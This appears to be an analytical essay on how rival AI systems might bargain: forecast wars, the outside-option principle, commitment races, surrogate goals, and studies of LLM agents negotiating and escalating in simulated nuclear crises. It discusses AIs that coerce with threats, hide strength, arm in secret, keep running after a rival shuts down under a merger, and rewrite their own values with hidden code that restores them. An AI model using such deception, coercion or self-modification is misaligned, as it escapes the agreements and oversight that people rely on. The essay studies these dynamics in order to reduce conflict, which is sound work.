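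## Whether predicting weapons can replace building them

An equal split signed early gives neither side a reason to arm, but a side that expects to be stronger may refuse to sign it. Some people think rival AIs could instead let strength decide how much weight each side's aims get, without building weapons. The AIs would predict how an arms race between them would end and divide their resources accordingly.

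### An exchange about a paperclipper's defenses

Two commenters argued about this under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a LessWrong post from 26 June 2017. The more optimistic one, like Alexander, thought sufficiently rational agents would settle instead of fighting. If a war with a paperclip-making AI would destroy X units, this commenter argued, it would be better to merge with it and spend X/2 on paperclips. A skeptic replied that the paperclipper would then gain by making itself harder to defeat, so it would invest in defenses or weapons, and the resulting arms race could turn into a war.

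The optimist answered that the paperclipper "doesn't need to invest anything". The AIs would merge at once, and their bargain would reflect the arms race and war they could have had, including everything both would have lost. For example, if the paperclipper had a button to destroy half of its rival's utility, the merged agent would give paperclips more weight.

That example doesn't quite support the answer, because the paperclipper already has the button. If owning a button gets an AI more weight, an AI without one has an incentive to build one. The answer works only if the paperclipper would get as much weight for a button it could build as for one it has built.

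### What a forecast saves

The guns model can make the optimist's claim precise. Two sides start with $R$ units each, and if they arm and then divide by the odds of winning, each spends half on guns and ends up with $R/2$. Suppose they can instead sign a binding deal before either buys a gun. If the talks fail they will arm, so the disagreement point is the forecast result of the arms race, $R/2$ each. But nobody has spent anything yet, so they still have $2R$ to divide. Splitting the surplus equally gives each side

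$$\frac{R}{2}+\frac{1}{2}(2R-R)=R.$$

With 50 units each, both keep all 50 instead of ending up with 25.

In this model, A gains nothing by building guns before the talks. Suppose A arrives with 25 guns, and B has none but could still buy them if the talks failed. The forecast stays the same, because both sides would have ended up with 25 guns anyway without a deal. But only 75 units are left to divide, so each side gets 37.5. If A arrived with 36 guns, it would get more than B, but only 36 units.

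This result depends on B having time to respond. If A could attack before B bought any guns, A would win everything with its 25 guns, so it could demand all 75 units.

### The incentive moves to whatever makes weapons possible

A forecast still favors the side that would do better in the arms race. Suppose research lets A make $k$ guns from each unit of resources, while B makes one. If they arm, they again spend half of everything, and A wins a fraction $\sqrt{k}/(1+\sqrt{k})$ of what remains. A deal signed before they buy guns therefore gives A

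$$\frac{R}{2}+R\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{1+\sqrt{k}}.$$

If $k$ is 4 and each side has 50 units, A gets 58.3 and B gets 41.7 with the deal, compared with 33.3 and 16.7 without it. The research is worth 8.3 units to A in both cases, so although the deal removes A's reason to buy guns, it doesn't weaken A's reason to learn how to make better ones.

B can do research too. Suppose the effectiveness of each side's guns equals the amount it spent earlier on research, and each side pays for that research out of other funds. The table shows what each side spends and what it has left after all costs.

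| When the sides sign a binding deal | Research | Guns | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.25 | 25 | 18.75 |
| After research, before guns | 6.25 | 0 | 43.75 |
| Before research | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Even if both sides sign a deal before starting research, each still has a reason to invest in laboratories and chips before the talks. If laboratories multiply the effect of research in the same way, each side will spend 6.25 units on them instead. A deal prevents only the spending that would have come after it. Diminishing returns would reduce these amounts but not eliminate them.

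The start date of the forecast race matters in a similar way. Suppose A and B make guns equally well today, but A will make four times as many per unit next year. A forecast of a race that starts now gives A 50 units, and a forecast of one that starts next year gives it 58.3, so A has a reason to delay. A commenter in the LessWrong thread also raised the possibility that a weaker side might draw out the talks while it gained power.

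The regress stops at whatever the two sides couldn't change, or had no reason to change, before they could first make a deal. Two AIs in different galaxies that never suspected each other's existence wouldn't have prepared to meet each other. But an AI that expected to meet some rival eventually would have a reason to build up its potential. For AIs built on Earth, the regress leads back to the people who decide how much computing power each system gets, and those people can't merge.

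The parties could try to stop the regress by measuring potential as of a past date, which nobody can now influence. A side that has grown since then would get less than it would under a forecast made today, so it might refuse.

Some investment in potential is also useful in itself. If A learns to make four units of goods from each unit of resources, the two sides have 250 units to divide instead of 100. The forecast deal gives A 104.2 and B 145.8, because B would win two thirds of the goods in an arms race. A still has a reason to make the discovery, because it gains 54 units. A race to develop general technology therefore wastes less than a race to build missiles.

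### Paying a rival not to build

States have made deals over weapons that had not yet been built. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, describes successful deals with Libya, South Korea and Australia, in which other states made concessions to stop these countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models repeated bargaining between a state that can pay to build weapons and a rival that can offer concessions to prevent it. If the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if weapons cost too much, the state doesn't build. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons program. The agreement doesn't need an outside enforcer because if the concessions stop, the state will start building and both sides will lose the savings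 they had been sharing.

Suppose A and B divide 100 units every year, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. B gets 20 units a year while it is unarmed. It can spend 100 units once to build weapons, which would get it 50 units a year from the next year on. If A offers B 38.9 units every year, B does no better by building. A keeps 61.1 units a year, which it prefers to getting 80 this year and 50 in every later year.

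If the weapons cost only 10 units, A would have to offer B 48.9 a year to stop it from building. A would rather have one more year with 80 units and then face an armed rival, which makes B's future worth 460 units in today's terms. If the weapons cost 30, A is willing to give B 46.7 a year, which is worth 467, so B is better off when the weapons are more expensive. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the announcement of a talk by Spaniel, likewise notes that states sometimes benefit by making their own nuclear options more costly.

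If the parties can't make binding commitments, having too much potential to build weapons can lower a side's share, which gives it a reason to limit that potential. A permanent merger would remove this reason because B could commit to never building weapons. The fewer resources its weapons required, the more A would concede in return for that commitment.

The talk announcement also describes two ways these deals can fail. If B expects to lose the ability to build weapons, it knows A will stop making concessions once that happens. And if A is unsure what B can build or has already built, A's best offer may leave some chance that B will build anyway. Duck of Minerva adds that Spaniel's model leaves out secret programs.

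### What the parties have to see and believe

Predicting weapons can replace building them only if two AIs meet before they arm, observe what each could build, agree on how an arms race would end, and make a deal that binds them both.

Without a binding deal, even a perfect forecast may not prevent an arms race. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two equal states that can see each other's weapons, add to them in every period and attack at any time. If they are patient enough, both build until neither could add enough weapons to win before the other responded. Suppose an attacker needs one and a half times as many weapons as the defender to win. If each side would notice after the other had added one unit, both stop at 3 units. If a side could add three units before its rival noticed, both would have to build 7. Both states know from the start how many weapons they will end up with,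 but they still have to build them because the weapons keep the peace stable.

War is also possible when arms are visible. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) studied countries that choose their weapons and then decide whether to fight. They found some chance of war in every period unless the damage from war is very small or very large.

The optimist on LessWrong suggested a way to make a merger binding. The AIs would agree on a design for a joint AI, build it where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. They would arrange each step so that cheating would help the other side. The skeptic pointed out that, at the last step, one AI could keep running after the other had shut down.

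Agreeing on the forecast may be just as hard. Another commenter, citing Fearon's work on private information, expected rivals to keep secrets whenever war was a real possibility. The optimist proposed that AIs that couldn't agree on who would win could simulate the war, or fight it in 1% of the universe, and accept the result as binding. But if the winner of a small war takes everything, both sides have as much reason to arm for it as for a full one, so they would have to limit what each could bring. If each owned half a unit in the test region and could use nothing else, together they could waste at most 1 unit out of 100. In a simulation, each side would want to overstate its own forces.

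Some advantages also disappear once the other side knows about them. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that states may hide their strength even when they could prove it, because an uninformed opponent may choose the wrong strategy. In the fight over 100 units, suppose A has a secret weapon that would raise its chance of winning from 60% to 75%, but that B could neutralize if it knew about it. If A revealed the weapon, it would lose this advantage and get 58 units. A surprise attack would give it an expected 60 units, so A attacks.

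A possible solution in the LessWrong thread is for B to commit in advance to giving A a larger share if A proves it has an advantage. One objection was that B would have to open its code to make this commitment visible, so both sides would need to reveal everything to a neutral arbiter before they could start bargaining. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, studied agents that can reveal private information on condition that the other agent has made suitable commitments. They proved that under certain conditions such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, and found cases where conditional disclosure allows full cooperation but unconditional disclosure doesn't.

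A promise by B to treat A's chance of winning as 75%, and not to use what it learned from A's disclosure, would prevent the surprise attack. But it would also give A more reason to build weapons secretly. Splitting the surplus would give A 70 units, so the weapon would be worth 12 units to A, compared with the 2 it could gain from a surprise attack.

### When each side can arm in secret

The forecasts so far assume that each side can predict how many weapons the other will build. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, modeled two states that start with no secrets, invest in military capacity and then bargain. They found that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

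Meirowitz and colleagues explain why peace cannot be predictable when arming is hidden. If both sides were certain to stay unarmed, either could secretly arm and overpower the other. If both were certain to arm and then settle, either could secretly not arm and save the money. Each side therefore arms with some probability, and some disputes end in war. Even the best forecast can give only the odds that a rival is armed.

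Those odds depend on how the parties expect to bargain. In an example from Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Investing in Failure*, an institution offers each side half of a prize, and either side can refuse and fight. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and arming costs 15. An armed side expects 70 from fighting an unarmed one, which expects 10, and two armed sides expect 15 each. Armed sides refuse the offer because they gain by fighting whenever the other side is unarmed. Each side arms a third of the time, and 56% of disputes end in war. Offering an equal split doesn't always prevent war here because the sides can arm secretly before they hear the offer.

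In Meirowitz and colleagues' model, talks can make war more likely by making arming less risky, and a mediator can reverse this. To see the size of these effects, suppose 100 units are in dispute and war destroys a fifth of them. An armed side beats an unarmed one three times in four, and arming lowers a side's payoff by 6 units. An armed side and an unarmed side settle at 60 to 40, while two unarmed sides split equally. Two armed sides each demand 60 and fight, so each can expect 40 units from the war.

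Arming gains a side 10 units against an unarmed rival and nothing against an armed one, since the side would get 40 either way. A side is therefore indifferent between arming and not arming when its rival has a 60% chance of being unarmed. In equilibrium, each side arms 40% of the time, and the chance of war is 16%.

Talks let two armed sides recognize each other and sometimes split the prize equally. Suppose this prevents one in ten of their wars. With talks, arming also gains a side 1 unit on average against an armed rival, so each side arms more often. The extra encounters between armed sides cause more wars than the talks prevent.

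| How the sides negotiate | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands without talks | 40% | 16% | 46.0 |
| Direct talks first | 44% | 18% | 45.6 |
| The best mediator | 36% | 11% | 46.7 |

In the last row, if only one side says it is armed, the mediator usually proposes 60–40, but proposes an equal split one time in ten. If both say they are armed, the mediator proposes an equal split 17.5% of the time and otherwise withdraws, which leads to war. When an armed side receives an equal offer, its rival is as likely to be armed as unarmed, so the armed side would expect 50 units from fighting and is willing to accept. These proposals leave unarmed sides slightly better off than without the mediator.

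The mediator must be able to quit, because otherwise an unarmed side could claim to be armed and get better terms without risking a war. Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had taken part in several international mediations, told Meirowitz and colleagues that mediators understand the value of a credible threat to quit. The team also proved that no other arrangement does better in their model without independent information about the sides or money to pay them.

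Rival AIs might build a program to act as the mediator. It would examine both of them, choose the merger weights and reveal nothing else. But a program that relied on their reports would sometimes have to let them fight after both had said they were armed, and both would then want to reopen the talks. The mediator's advantage survives a small chance of further talks but not a large one, so AIs that could always renegotiate might lose that advantage.

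If the program could inspect weapons directly, it wouldn't have to depend on reports. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections or espionage would increase or reduce arming. In a related model, *Strategic Investments in Bargaining Positions* finds that failed agreements and investment waste less in total when the parties see each other's investments imperfectly than when they see them exactly. Making AIs' weapons visible would help them agree on a forecast, but it might also lead them to invest more in weapons before they meet.

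## Whether the stronger party would accept a rule that ignores threats

Under the no-interaction baseline, A gets 45 of the 100 units, although it expects 48 from a war. If A values resources linearly and cares about nothing else, it will refuse. But it would gain only 3 units by fighting, so a small change could bring it to sign. If a war would destroy a quarter of the resources instead of a fifth, A would expect only 45 from fighting. If A is risk averse, with utility equal to the square root of what it holds, it values a 60% chance of 80 units no more than a guaranteed 28.8. And if other agents would refuse to trade with an aggressor, A might lose more than 3 units of business. (Gauthier's argument that coerced bargains don't last gives A a further reason to want fair terms, though not if the merger is irreversible.)

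B could also give A the missing 3 units. B would keep 52, much more than the 42 it gets when the two sides start from their fighting payoffs and split the surplus. A's fighting payoff would then set a minimum for A's share but wouldn't otherwise affect the division. There is some reason to think self-interested bargainers would treat the fighting payoff this way even if nobody asked them to be fair.

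### When a good alternative earns nothing

Economists often treat what a bargainer could get elsewhere as its disagreement payoff. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called this naive. Their analysis follows the outside-option principle, which holds that an alternative affects the deal only if the bargainer would really leave to take it.

Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to divide 100 units, and each refusal causes a delay that shrinks the total by 1%. If neither could fight, the side making the first offer would get about 50.25 units. The other would get 49.75, as much as it could expect from refusing and making its own offer. Now suppose A can answer an offer by starting a war worth 48 units to it. If B offers 49.75, A can threaten to fight, but fighting would leave it with 1.75 units less than accepting. B knows this, so it has no reason to offer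 more. As the loss from each delay gets smaller, the division approaches 50–50.

If A had a 70% chance of winning, a war would be worth 56 units to A, so A would rather fight than take half. B would then have to offer A 56 units, but no more. The table compares this with two other rules. In the last column, A gets its 45 units from the no-interaction baseline, or its fighting payoff if that is higher.

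| A's chance of winning | A's fighting payoff | Split the surplus | Outside-option principle | Baseline with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 60% | 48 | 58 | 50 | 48 |
| 62.5% | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 56 | 66 | 56 | 56 |
| 90% | 72 | 82 | 72 | 72 |

Under the outside-option principle, A gains nothing from arming until its chance of winning passes 62.5%. Beyond that, each extra percentage point is worth 0.8 units, the same as under the split-the-surplus rule, so a side already past the threshold has as much reason to arm under either rule. Weapons that raise A's chance from 60% to 70% gain it 6 units under the outside-option principle, instead of 8.

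A purely destructive threat gains nothing when the two sides are evenly matched. If B can impose an extra loss of 30 units on A in a war, A's payoff from fighting falls from 48 to 18, but the division stays at 50–50. The same threat gained B 15 units under the split-the-surplus rule. It can still help B against a stronger rival. If A has a 70% chance of winning, the threat lowers A's payoff from fighting from 56 to 26, so A no longer prefers war to an equal split, and B's share rises from 44 to 50. Like the ROSE value, the principle limits how much a side can gain from destructive threats, which here can raise its share no higher than an equal split.

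Whether the two sides would stay unarmed depends on how much a few guns improve the odds of winning. The outside-option principle can't keep them unarmed if a single gun beats an unarmed rival, but it does better if the odds depend on the difference between the two arsenals. Suppose the sides compete for a fixed 100 units, a war destroys a fifth of them, and each side pays for its own guns. Under the split-the-surplus rule, neither side arms as long as ten guns against none would win no more than 62% of the time. Under the outside-option principle, that limit rises to about 72%.

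### Choosing a war or stumbling into one

The principle assumes that war begins only when one side decides to start it. But war might also break out during talks without either side wanting it, perhaps because one misread a military exercise. Every refused offer then exposes both sides to that risk, and A can hold out longer because it would do better in the war. If each refusal carries a 1% risk of war and delay does no other harm, A gets about 58 units, the same as under the split-the-surplus rule.

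So the choice between 50–50 and 58–42 depends partly on how wars start. Rivals that set up reliable safeguards against accidental war before they negotiate would also reduce the reward for arming. Harm that B can inflict during the talks works like the risk of accidental war. If B can damage A every day until they agree, as strikers can damage an employer, A will concede something to finish sooner.

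The outcome also depends on who can leave the talks, and when. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared two kinds of alternating-offer bargaining in an experiment. In a "bazaar", only the side answering an offer can leave. In a "high-tech market", the side that made the offer can also leave if the other refuses it. Theory predicts that whoever makes the first offer gets much more in the high-tech market, because the other side can no longer gain by threatening delay. The results supported this prediction, with some qualification. Two AIs that could attack at any moment would be closer to the high-tech market, so a strong side that made the first offer might get more than the simple principle predicts.

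### How people treat outside options

An experiment can distinguish the two theories by giving one side an alternative worth less than half of the total. Suppose one player could leave with 40 units out of 100 and the other with nothing. Splitting the surplus gives them 70 and 30, while the outside-option principle gives them 50 each. In a 1989 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, the outside-option principle did well compared with the conventional approach of splitting the surplus.

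Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, tested both theories on agreements that nobody enforces. They call the outside-option principle "deal-me-out" and the other rule "split-the-difference". Their models assume that people are honest but find it hard to resist the temptation to break their word. A version of deal-me-out that allows for these temptations clearly did best. Such agreements are closer to what two rivals could make with no court to enforce them, although the rivals would face much larger temptations.

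The principle has a weakness when one side is much stronger, because that side gains nothing from the deal. At a 70% chance of victory, A gets 56 units whether it signs or fights. If B thinks the odds are 69% and offers 55.2, A goes to war, and the two lose 20 units over a disagreement about 0.8. Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1995), in *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, studied a game with a similar danger. One player claims part of a cake while the other either makes her own claim or leaves with a fixed payment. If the first player claims slightly too much, the other can leave, and the first player gets nothing. B could avoid war by offering a few extra units as a margin for error, but A would then have a reason to exaggerate its strength.

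### Refusing by a calibrated chance

The outside-option principle describes what A can get if both sides bargain patiently. A might instead make a single large demand and refuse to discuss it. B could then use Yudkowsky's method, which is to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that A expects less from it than from a fair split. With 12 units to share and a fair split of 6 each, B would accept a demand for 7 with a probability just under 6/7. For a demand of 8, the probability would be a little further below 6/8, so that A expects less from larger demands than from smaller ones. B doesn't need to know whether a demand comes from greed or an honest mistake.

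The more a refusal hurts the other side, the less often a player has to refuse in order to make a threat unprofitable. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken would each lose 100 in a crash, and when only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each could expect 2. If one driver is committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time and still leave that driver with less on average than the coin toss would.

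A war hurts A much less than a crash would, because A expects 48 units from it. If B thinks A's fair share is $F$ and A demands $D$, B has to keep its probability of accepting just below

$$\frac{F-48}{D-48}.$$

The table gives the results for several cases.

| What B thinks is fair for A | What A demands | Highest chance that B accepts | B's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 60 | 83% | 38.7 |
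| 50 | 52 | 50% | 40 |
| 50 | 58 | 20% | 34 |
| 45 | Anything above 48 | 0% | 32 |

B can defend an equal split in this way, but it loses a lot if A demands more anyway. When A demands 58, B would get 42 by accepting but expects only 34 by following its policy. Committing to the policy makes sense only if A knows about it beforehand and demands less because of it. B can't defend the no-interaction baseline at all, because A gets more than 45 even when B always refuses.

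B needs to know A's payoff from fighting to work out these probabilities. If B has no idea what that payoff is, it can't tell how often it has to refuse, and refusing every time may be the only sure way to make the demand unprofitable.

B might not see the demand clearly either. For example, B may be unable to tell exactly how much A's proposed design for the merged agent favors A. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder who sees the other side's claim only roughly. The responder can't always accept, because the claimant would then demand so much that the responder would do better by fighting. In the best equilibrium, the claimant claims everything that peace would save, and the responder accepts unless the claim looks too large. In the 100-unit example, if the error in B's estimate of the claim is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 units, B refuses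 4.5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 6, B refuses about 17% of the time. War can break out even though both sides know each other's preferences and can divide the prize however they like, so Wolitzky suggests adding unclear offers to Fearon's explanations for war.

### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Calibrated refusal is meant to discourage greed, but it also punishes honest disagreement. Suppose A sincerely thinks 58–42 is fair, B thinks 50–50 is fair, and both use the method. If A proposes its division, B accepts at most 20% of the time. If B proposes an equal split, A accepts at most 56% of the time, because B expects 32 from a war and accepting more often would raise B's expected payoff above the 42 A thinks it deserves. If each is equally likely to propose, the chance of war is about 62%. The expected loss is 12.4 units, more than the 8 units they disagree about.

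*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem in AI agents that different developers train separately. In one of its games, two players each choose between two options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first option gives them 4 and 1, which is the larger total, and the second gives them 2 each, which is better for the worse-off player. A coin flip between the two gives them an expected 3 and 1.5. This is Nash's solution, because it maximizes the product of their gains. A developer could reasonably defend any of these choices, but two agents that follow different principles may end up with nothing.

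Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated version of this game and a more complex one in which players move around a grid collecting coins. They also trained agents on games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In those games, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together, even when they followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the coin game, some agents mistook the other's attempt at a fair outcome for cheating and punished it.

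The agents did better when they could switch between several principles, because they then failed to coordinate only if no principle was acceptable to both. But flexibility can leave an agent with a smaller share. If B accepts either 50–50 or 58–42 and A accepts only 58–42, they will settle on 58–42. Each side therefore has a reason to hold a narrow idea of fairness and to make sure that the other side is flexible.

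### Racing to commit first

The most extreme way to be inflexible is to commit before the other side does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their options maliciously. Suppose A commits to fighting unless it gets 67 units. If B is such an agent, it will accept the remaining 33, since a war would give it only 32. If B had committed first, it could have kept 51 and left A with 49. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible. If both do so before seeing the other's commitment, their demands add up to 118 units and they go to war.

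Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can have disastrous results. An agent that takes time to think about what its rival will do may discover that the rival has already committed, and then have to give in. It may therefore prefer to commit before it understands the situation. Similarly, Wolitzky finds that when both sides make claims, each does better if it sees the other's claims less precisely. AI developers could also build commitments into a system before it can judge whether those commitments are wise.

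Yudkowsky is more confident than Kokotajlo that capable agents will find a way out. If B accepts committed demands no more often than other demands, A gains nothing by committing. But A could just as well commit to ignoring B's policy. B also has to distinguish a rival's commitment from an ordinary obstacle. It should get out of the way of a falling boulder, since refusing to move won't make boulders less likely to fall. A might exploit this by posing as such an obstacle, for instance by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate.

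The two sides could agree that no commitment binds them until a waiting period ends. Each would then see what the other planned to commit to and could withdraw its own commitment before the deadline. This would prevent some accidental clashes, although both might try to decide last. It would come too late to affect any commitments they had made before they met.

### How language-model agents bargain under pressure

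In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) test how AI agents respond when they have a poor fallback. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for the buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else would pay anything for it. The buyer then names a price, and the seller can only accept or refuse.

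In 288 games without a contract, no seller adapted the product. Buyers offered almost nothing, and the sellers accepted. In an earlier experiment where human pairs played a similar game, sellers invested 41.5% of the time. Still no seller adapted when Yao and colleagues told the agents that $15,000 was a commonly quoted but non-binding price. All 288 sellers adapted when the buyer had to choose between paying $15,000 and getting nothing, but none adapted when the buyer could turn down that price and then make its own offer.

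The agents were told to maximize profit, but when a second experiment removed that instruction, sellers adapted just as often under the three contract arrangements it covered. The agents responded to what the other side could do next, and a suggested price had no effect unless it was binding. This counts against any rule that depends on both sides respecting a fair baseline. Such a seller would presumably refuse 45 units if it could get 48 by fighting. However, one side in these games could make a final offer and the other had nothing to fall back on, so the games don't test whether the agents would follow the outside-option principle in longer talks.

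Training agents to bargain may not make them fairer. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two language-model agents that trained together reached an aggressive outcome rather than a cooperative midpoint. It favored the seller, and the two agents got less in total than untrained agents did.

Threats also seem to win concessions but make failed negotiations more common. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a meeting time. Agents instructed to use coercion got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% ended without a deal.

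Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. When both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict escalated faster.

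Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of the games with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from winning all of its games to winning a third. An agent's behavior in talks without a deadline may therefore not predict what it will do under one. Payne's models played national leaders in contests that always produced a winner, and they could not sign a binding merger, so they may have been less willing to compromise than two AIs negotiating one would be. Still, the results give little reason to assume a credible threat will make an AI back down. Some researchers are therefore looking for ways to limit the damage when an agent refuses a threat, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests one of them.

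## Whether agreements can make carried-out threats harmless

The parties can limit the damage from refused threats, without first settling who deserves what, by changing only what happens when bargaining fails.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would have gone, so the parties don't have to predict the outcome.

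### Two delegates and a desert

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a delegate, who either demands the desert or holds back. The table gives the payoffs when both countries have armies.

| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also do without an army and send only its leader to claim the desert. If both countries did this, there would be no war and each would get 1. But an unarmed country would lose 5 if it faced an armed one, so both raise armies.

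The two governments can do better by changing their delegates' instructions. They forbid the delegates to raise an army and reward them as if a clash between the two leaders were as bad as a war. The delegates then face the same table as before, including the −3 for a clash, so they should make the same choices. But when both demand the desert, their countries actually get 1 each instead of −3. Each government's new instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones.

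Suppose each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country has an expected payoff of 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions. If the delegates would always have clashed, the new instructions raise each country's payoff from −3 to 1. If they would never have clashed, nothing changes. The governments can therefore agree to the new instructions even if they disagree about how likely war was.

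This argument assumes that delegates will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. A delegate who cares about anything besides the reward might demand more once a clash can't kill anyone.

Other conflicts need different substitutes. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest replacing a war over territory with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. In the fight over 100 units, failed talks would then be worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, instead of 48 and 32.

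### Giving threats a harmless target

A lottery can replace a war over resources, but not a threat whose only purpose is to hurt someone. The target of such a threat can adopt a surrogate goal, meaning it comes to care about something harmless so that others will threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

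Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives an example in which Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob can now get the same money by threatening to make the sphere. If Alice refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

In the 100-unit example, B's threat to impose a loss of 30 on A moves the split from 58–42 to 43–57. Suppose A adopts a surrogate goal and comes to dislike a platinum sphere as much as it would dislike that loss. B can then get the same 57 units by threatening to make a sphere. A still gives up 15 units, and Baumann accepts that surrogate goals don't prevent losses from extortion. But if the talks fail and B carries out its threat, A is left with the 48 units it expects from a war, instead of the 18 it would have had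 after the original threat.

B also needs a reason to switch to the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni suggests in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that A should concede to a surrogate threat as often as it would to an ordinary threat that is slightly worse for B to carry out. B then does slightly better by threatening the sphere. If B doubts that A cares about spheres, A can make this advantage larger.

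Baumann wants the change to make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish A for the change by harming what A originally valued. If it makes them more attractive, A will face more of them. For example, Bob might never risk a death threat because it is illegal, but he might threaten to make a sphere. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

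*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. The surrogate goal is to prevent people from burning money. In one of the 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will spend a certain sum spreading rumors about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same sum instead. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often in both cases.

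Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked much worse than two other methods. One was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. The other used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Both methods handled surrogate threats about equally well, but the separate prompts had fewer side effects on the model's other behavior. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the comparison may differ for current models.

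In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions against doing so. The experiments cover only the target's behavior, but surrogate goals work only if threateners notice them, believe in them and change their threats.

### Changing an agent's values so that it refuses

An agent that can rewrite its values could instead make itself unwilling to give in. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might change its utility function so that yielding to blackmail would greatly lower its utility. It would have a reason to do this if it cared how other agents treated it, they could see at least part of its utility function, and it expected the change to serve its current aims. Blackmailers who believed it would never give in would probably leave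 it alone.

Blackmail is hard to define. Suppose two agents will get $100 if they agree how to split it. An agent that won't take less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one that asks for $50 seems reasonable. A barista also refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95, but that is ordinary trade. An AI that refused too many kinds of demands would miss useful deals, such as paying an enemy to become an ally.

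Blackmailers can use the same ability to commit to their threats. Other agents may also suspect that an AI has hidden code that will later restore its old values.

A surrogate goal would be especially useful when an agent that can't give in to a threat meets one that can't back down from it, because the threat will then be carried out. Baumann suggests that an agent might adopt a surrogate goal before it tries anything that makes threats less profitable, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate.

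Miller and colleagues also describe a way to benefit from enemies. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet hostile agents could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original aim. Baumann considers a similar idea and warns that it seems particularly brittle.

### Programs that renegotiate

Even if an improvement would benefit both sides, each may worry that agreeing to it will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied when each side would still want to agree. In their model, each side submits a program that can read the other program's source code. Each side may be wrong about which program the other will submit, so the two programs can make incompatible demands.

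One of their examples has two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing. They can avoid this by using programs that renegotiate:

1. Each program checks whether the other is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
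2. If both are willing, they work out what their original strategies would lead to.
3. Each program lists outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both sides.
4. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that appears on both. Otherwise, the original result stands.

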